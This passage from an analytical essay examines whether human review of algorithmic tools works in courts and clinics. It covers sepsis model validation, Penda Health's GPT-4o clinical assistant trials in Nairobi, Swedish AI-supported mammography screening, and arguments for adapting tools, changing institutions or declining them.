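Another argument for human oversight is that overseers do more than correct predictions, since a judge also applies legal aims that a score omits. Green answers that people who see a score give more attention to what it measures and less to the other aims. This happens to some extent, but it does not eliminate discretion. Virginia's judges continued to treat young defendants leniently although the score favored harsher treatment.

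Green's claim that oversight legitimises bad tools is harder to test. He gives examples of officials who cite human review when they defend a system, but these do not show how many governments would have rejected the system if the law had not offered human review as a safeguard. Some might have adopted it anyway, with nobody checking. But he is right that even perfect checking would not help where the objection is to a tool's purpose. A system that identifies protesters without error may still violate their rights.

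Green does not recommend removing people, but would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with experimental evidence that its staff can oversee it and make better decisions with it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule requiring its city council to approve surveillance technology. Councillors may not understand the tool either, and Green concedes that robust public participation is an unsolved problem. Still, unlike a clerk with three minutes per case, a council can take months over a single decision and can reject the whole system.

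The same doubts about human checking have led others to the opposite conclusion. A 2026 viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA predicted that AI alone would give better care in cognitive medical tasks than physicians or physicians working with AI, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Two of its four authors have commercial positions in autonomous care, as epocrates notes. Green would accept automation where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, but not where staff must weigh conflicting aims for an individual. Many medical decisions are of that kind because patients want different things.

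Green's strongest argument is that agencies that rely on human review should have to show that it works, which few have tried to do.

### Conditions for real authority

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* calls for minimum conditions for meaningful human control, and notes that existing frameworks do not clearly define what level of review remains meaningful as systems become more autonomous. The conditions follow from what a person needs to stop a wrong recommendation. They need evidence of the mistake that does not come from the system, time to look at it before the action takes effect, and an understanding of what it means. They must also have the right to refuse, and be able to use it without expecting to suffer for it.

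| Condition | A question that tests it | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Could the reviewer learn that the advice is wrong without the system? | Officers checking Lavender's lists mainly confirmed that the person was male |
| Time | Can the reviewer open the original evidence in the minutes available? | Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim |
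| Competence | Can the reviewer judge the case, and do they know where the tool tends to fail? | Staff at Duke could not explain the sepsis scores |
| Standing to refuse | Does the reviewer's refusal stop the action? | Junior doctors did not feel able to question a consultant's prescription |
| No penalty for justified refusal | What happened to the last person who refused? | Jurors sided with the patient more often when a radiologist had rejected a correct AI finding |

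All five conditions must hold for the person to be able to stop a wrong recommendation, so small gaps compound. If each holds in 80% of cases, independently of the others, the person can stop a wrong recommendation in only 33% of cases (0.8⁵). Perfect training would raise this only to 41%. If the reviewers have no independent information, the figure is zero, however well the institution meets the other conditions.

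For overseers, knowing the subject and having seen a list of the tool's past failures are probably more useful than understanding how the algorithm works. Many of the policies Green surveyed call for that understanding, but he cites research in which making a model more transparent left people less able to detect its mistakes. Overseers also need practice to become competent. Morgan and colleagues warn that if automation takes over parts of a trainee's work, the trainee may later be unable to oversee the system that does it.

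Penalties can override all the other conditions. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that a recommendation is wrong. If a mistaken refusal brings three times as much blame as a mistaken approval, the expected blame is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for refusing and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for approving, so the reviewer will approve a recommendation they believe is probably wrong. The institution should therefore judge refusals and approvals alike by what the reviewer knew at the time. The AMA's framework suggests a basis for this, since it assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

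An institution can check whether its reviewers have this authority by planting recommendations it knows are wrong in a training exercise and counting how many the reviewers stop. The exercise should use the normal workload and chain of command, because reviewers will do better than usual if they have extra time and no senior colleague in the room. They may still do better than usual if they know it is a test, so a poor result is more informative than a good one.

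## Adapting the tool, changing the institution or doing without

When a tool does not suit a workplace, the institution can change the tool, change its own routines, or do without the tool. Most organisations start by changing the tool, but often find that some of their routines have to change too.

### Steps in fitting a system to its setting

| Step | What the organisation does | Faults it can catch |
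|---|---|---|
| Study the existing decision | Watches how staff decide now, and who talks to whom | Nobody makes the decision that the tool is supposed to support |
| Design with users | Lets staff try early versions and object | Advice that comes too late or interrupts too often |
| Local validation | Tests the model on the site's own past cases | Poor accuracy, or a threshold that suits a different site |
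| Silent period | Runs the system on live cases without showing staff the output | Late or missing data, and more alerts than staff can answer |
| Staged rollout | Gives the tool to some staff or sites before others | Unexpected effects on workload and behaviour |
| Monitoring | Tracks outputs, responses and outcomes | Falling accuracy, and staff who stop responding |
| Named person who can switch it off | Gives one official the power to stop the system | Faults that people have noticed but nobody has acted on |

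The order matters because a fault usually takes more work to fix the later it appears. Some faults cannot show up in tests on past records. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, point out that developers often let a model use a blood result from the moment a nurse took the sample, although the laboratory reports it later. Such a model looks accurate on old cases but performs worse in live use, which a silent period would reveal. A silent period cannot show how staff will respond to the model, because they do not see its output.

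A tool's accuracy is harder to monitor if the tool works. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, a study of Sepsis Watch at Duke, notes that alerts may prompt treatment for patients who then never develop sepsis. Suppose 20 alerts are correct and staff treat eight of the patients early enough to prevent sepsis. The records will show 12 correct alerts and eight false ones, so the model will seem to have become less accurate. Retraining it on those records would teach it not to flag patients like those eight.

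The person who can switch the system off needs a rule agreed in advance, such as switching it off if fewer than one alert in ten is correct for two months. Otherwise they have to persuade the managers who bought the system to stop using it. They also need a plan for working without it, because staff may have stopped making the checks they used to make.

### Local validation at Summa Health

*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke's sepsis model on 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a hospital group in Ohio. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960. The researchers, some of whom had helped develop the model, concluded that it transferred well.

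An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, shows how much the model's usefulness could still vary. The last column gives the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged when researchers set each department's threshold so that 20% of alerts were correct.

| Emergency department | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Akron City Hospital | 0.919 | 76.2% |
| Barberton hospital | 0.906 | 70.9% |
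| Wadsworth (no hospital attached) | 0.928 | 61.2% |
| Green (no hospital attached) | 0.960 | 27.0% |

Green had the best AUC and by far the lowest share of cases flagged. Sepsis is probably rarer there, which makes it harder to keep one alert in five correct but doesn't affect the AUC. A manager who saw only the AUC would expect Green to benefit most. The model could flag 60% of Green's cases if staff accepted about one correct alert in six, which might be worthwhile. Valan and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold after a silent trial in which front-line clinicians check whether the flagged patients deserve a review.

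The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a blood culture. If doctors never suspected an infection, an alert for that patient therefore counted as a false alarm even if it was right. The study also used only past records, so it could not show whether Summa's staff would act on the alerts or whether patients would benefit.

Thresholds can vary even more with other models. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers four health systems that had each tuned the second version of Epic's model on their own patients. The score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have missed many more cases.

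### A language-model assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. In February 2024 Penda gave them a language-model assistant that they could consult by clicking a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored feedback that was correct and useful.

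Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that replaced it, AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record whenever the clinician finished a section. It showed a green tick if it found no problem and a yellow bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician could ignore. A serious concern produced a red alert that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though they could keep their original decision.

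Much of the design work concerned timing. Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so Penda moved the check earlier. It also relaxed the alerts about incomplete patient histories, which were reasonable, but obeying them all would have required too large a change in how clinicians took notes.

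Penda also changed its own routines. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, too late for a warning to help. Managers coached them to write notes during the visit.

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the other half, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool checked the records of 5,666 of those visits for errors.

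In the first month, clinicians with the tool received training but little further encouragement. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert whether or not the clinician had the tool, so showing clinicians the alerts made little difference. Penda then chose a respected clinician at each clinic to promote the tool, coached individuals, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made each kind of error than those without it.

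| Type of error | First month | After the rollout effort began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer | 16.0% fewer |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer | 12.7% fewer |

The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49% in the later period. The rollout effort probably explains part of the improvement since the first month, but the study cannot show how much, because Penda had also made the software faster and the clinicians had gained practice. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods also overlap.

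The error ratings have weaknesses too. The physicians judged written records, so better notes could have been mistaken for better care, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff took part in the analysis.

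Comparing clinicians by their unresolved alerts also rewards them for agreeing with the tool. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits left with a red alert about treatment, so in roughly a third the clinician may have been right to keep the plan. A clinician who wanted a better ranking might have changed the plan anyway.

### A randomised trial of the same assistant

Penda's clinics began a trial four days after the first study ended, with patients' recovery as the main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary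 care trial*. Several of the researchers worked for Penda.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% CI 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference could also be due to chance. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

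As in the first study, the written record improved. Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so a better plan may rarely change what happens within two weeks. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

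The trial offered clinicians no incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. More encouragement might have led them to follow it more often. It might not have changed the main result, since the earlier study, despite its coaching, also found no clear benefit in how patients felt.

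### The case for adapting the tool

Sokol and colleagues argue that medical AI often fails because developers build it around available data and benchmarks, with too little attention to how doctors reason. They ask developers to fit tools into established workflows and support the thinking doctors already do.

In one of their examples, two patients have identical readings at noon, but one is deteriorating and the other is recovering. A model that uses only the noon readings gives both the same score, although a doctor who has followed them would treat them differently. Sokol and colleagues would prefer software that projects how each patient might progress under different treatments, and how the outlook would change with each possible result of a missing test. The doctor could then compare several options instead of only accepting or rejecting a single recommendation.

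Supporters of respecting established practice draw their best evidence from neonatal intensive care. Nurses there could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections without seeing blood results, but could not explain how. Researchers studied individual incidents, identified the signs the nurses had used, and built a training programme from them. Some of these signs were the opposite of those in adults. A tool designed without those nurses would probably have omitted the signs, and a hospital that told nurses to follow the tool could have lost their knowledge.

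The article presents an argument and reports no trial. Fitting a tool to existing practice limits how much the tool can improve that practice. Penda's clinicians accepted the relaxed alerts about patient histories more easily, but those alerts did less to encourage them to take fuller histories.

### Norms that a tool should not fit

Adapting the tool is hardest to defend when the established practice is harmful. Doctors who suspect sepsis give antibiotics quickly, and Sokol and colleagues cite estimates that more than 98% of newborns treated on this principle receive antibiotics unnecessarily or for too long. They also warn that a model trained on medical records may repeat the doctors' errors they contain. A model that learned to prescribe as doctors do would often agree with them and produce few alerts, but it would help the overtreatment continue.

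Among the patients with a high fever whose treatment researchers examined at Penda, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 79% without the tool and 76% with it. Fewer than half in either group received the correct treatment, which sometimes meant no antibiotic. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the prescribing habit may be too ingrained for advice to change, though the sample was small.

Fitting a tool to judges' bail decisions could protect an unjust norm. Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation for lenient bail if the defendant was Black. Suppose judges override it for 40 of every 100 Black defendants and 25 of every 100 similar white defendants. A court that treated overrides as a sign of poor fit might adjust the tool until judges stopped overriding it. The tool would then recommend harsher bail for those 40 Black defendants and 25 white ones.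 The disparity would be the same, but the tool's official recommendations would now support it, and there would be no overrides to reveal it.

Supporters of adaptation can reply that they want tools to fit the timing and routines of the work without copying its mistakes. Sokol and colleagues, for example, want software to promote best practice. An alert can arrive at a convenient moment and still contradict what the clinician was about to do, as AI Consult's red alerts often did.

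That reply works less well when the harmful norm concerns who may speak. A hospital where junior doctors hesitate to question consultants could send antibiotic alerts directly to the consultants. This would respect prescribing etiquette and might stop some unnecessary drugs, but juniors would be no freer to speak up about mistakes that the software does not cover. It may be a sensible compromise for a hospital that wants quick results, as long as managers do not treat it as a substitute for changing the etiquette.

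### Replacing a rule in Swedish breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, although breast radiologists are in short supply. In the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University, which ran the trial. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

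| Outcome | AI-supported screening compared with double reading |
|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 29% more |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% in both groups |
| Interval cancers | No worse, within the trial's margin |

The first two figures come from Nordic Life Science's *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening* and the third from epocrates. A 44% fall in workload means 100 mammograms needed about 112 readings instead of 200, so radiologists still read every mammogram once but only about 12 in 100 a second time.

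Interval cancers are the most important check on the new rule. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define them as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If single reading missed many cancers, interval cancers would increase. The trial tested whether they increased by more than a margin fixed in advance, and they did not. ecancer reports 12% fewer cancer diagnoses in the years after AI-supported screening. That is encouraging, but the trial was designed to show that the new method is no worse, so it is weaker evidence that the method is better.

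MASAI is a good argument for changing the institution, because a tool that fitted the old rule, which required two radiologists to read every mammogram, would have saved much less work. The AI marks might still have helped radiologists find more cancers under that rule. The researchers also tested the change on an outcome that matters to patients before recommending it.

One objection is that screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, and treating them does the women no good. The extra cancers in MASAI were mainly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, some of which might never have become dangerous. Women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years, which suggests that at least some of the early detection was useful. Evidence on deaths will take much longer.

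### Gains that shrink as staff adapt

People may behave differently once a trial ends and a new arrangement becomes routine. Risk scores seem to have lost some of their early influence on judges in Kentucky and Virginia. At Penda, the clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved improved at first but slipped back towards the end of the first study, even though the coaching continued.

In breast screening, radiologists may gradually become less careful with mammograms they know the AI system has rated low risk. Suppose low-risk mammograms contain 20 of every 100 cancers and a careful single reader finds ten of them. If readers find only five after several years, the programme will miss five more cancers in every 100. Nobody will know until those cancers appear, perhaps two years later. Trainees who have never worked without the system may also be less able to notice its mistakes, and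 Agweyu and colleagues raise a similar worry about clinicians' skills.

Adaptation can also make a tool more useful. At Penda, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Those who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool warned them. If that learning lasted, a short trial would underestimate the value of a tool like this.

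A screening programme could check for declining attention by still having two radiologists read a random 5% of the low-risk mammograms. In a programme of 100,000 mammograms with about 88,000 single readings, this would add 4,400 readings and reduce the workload saving from 44% to about 42%. The first reader would not know which mammograms were in the sample. But low-risk mammograms contain few cancers, so one programme might need years of results, or data from other programmes, to detect a modest decline.

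Courts have no equivalent check, because needless detentions stay hidden. Judges could return to their old habits, or follow the tool too readily, without this showing in the outcomes.

### Declining to use a tool

In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, an American organisation that had spent years promoting risk assessment as an alternative to money bail, withdrew its support for pretrial risk assessment tools. It argued that the data behind the tools reflect structural racism in policing and the courts, and that using even well-designed tools deepens the inequity.

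A better fit would not resolve this objection. Even if a judge received a well-calibrated score at the right moment and understood it, the score would still rest on the same data. Supporters of withdrawal can also argue that the tools have often achieved little, as in Dane County, and that courts can send hearing reminders without ranking anyone by risk.

The main objection to withdrawing the tool is that judges without a score still read the defendant's arrest record and may weigh it more harshly or less consistently. Withdrawal would also give up any gains like those Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for New York, although those gains depend on judges following the algorithm.

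The case for withdrawing the tool depends on what replaces it. The case is strong if a legislature requires release for most charges, because the court then has less need for a score. If judges go back to setting money bail as they see fit, people whom a low score might have helped could stay in jail because they cannot pay. A court that adopted a tool mainly to reduce detention should also compare it with changing the law, which would not depend on judges' willingness to follow a recommendation.

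An institution can also reasonably decline a complex tool because a simpler one is enough. Before Penda used language models, it built simple reminders for common conditions into its electronic records. Within a year, adherence to the guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to more than 90%, helped by other quality improvement work. The reminders covered too few conditions to replace a broader assistant, but a clinic with a few well-understood problems might need nothing more.

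### Evidence for choosing among the three

To choose sensibly, an institution needs to know how good its decisions are now, what it could achieve without the tool, and whether any gain lasts. In an invented example, a hospital group randomly assigns its wards to four arrangements and counts harmful errors per 1,000 decisions.

| Arrangement | First six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 100 | 100 |
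| Better routine without the tool | 85 | 86 |
| Tool fitted to current practice | 88 | 92 |
| Tool with a changed practice | 70 | 84 |

In a trial of only the first and third arrangements, the tool would at first appear to prevent 12 errors, although a better routine prevents 15 without it. A six-month trial of all four would show a large advantage for changing the practice around the tool. After two years, that advantage over the better routine is only two errors per 1,000, which might not justify the cost of the software and the staff time.

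Few trials include a group that works without the tool but gets the same attention from managers. Penda, for example, could have coached some clinicians using the silent alerts it was already recording. This comparison would separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of closer attention from managers.

The hospital should also check the results for different groups of patients, because an arrangement that prevents more errors overall might still increase them for patients whose records are incomplete. It must not measure error simply as disagreement with current practice, or a tool that correctly advises against antibiotics will be counted as wrong on a ward that overuses them.

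When the tool and a professional norm conflict, the hospital can check what happens in the cases where staff follow the norm. If nurses override low scores because babies look unwell, and those babies often turn out to have infections, the tool should change. If clinicians override advice against antibiotics, and their patients recover no faster than similar patients who went without, the practice should change. Staff need the time, information and standing to override the tool during the comparison, or the results will mostly reflect who felt free to disagree.

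Some disputes will remain even with good data. A trial can estimate how many people a risk tool would keep out of jail and how many new arrests would follow, but its results cannot settle whether a court should be allowed to use arrest records shaped by unequal policing. Legislatures or elected local bodies should settle that question openly before a court buys the software, since a tool in daily use is harder to reject.

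An institution that declines a tool should still measure its own decisions. A court that rejects risk scores because they disadvantage Black defendants can publish its detention rates for similar defendants of different races. If the gap stays the same, the court has avoided widening it with software but still has to find another way to close it.
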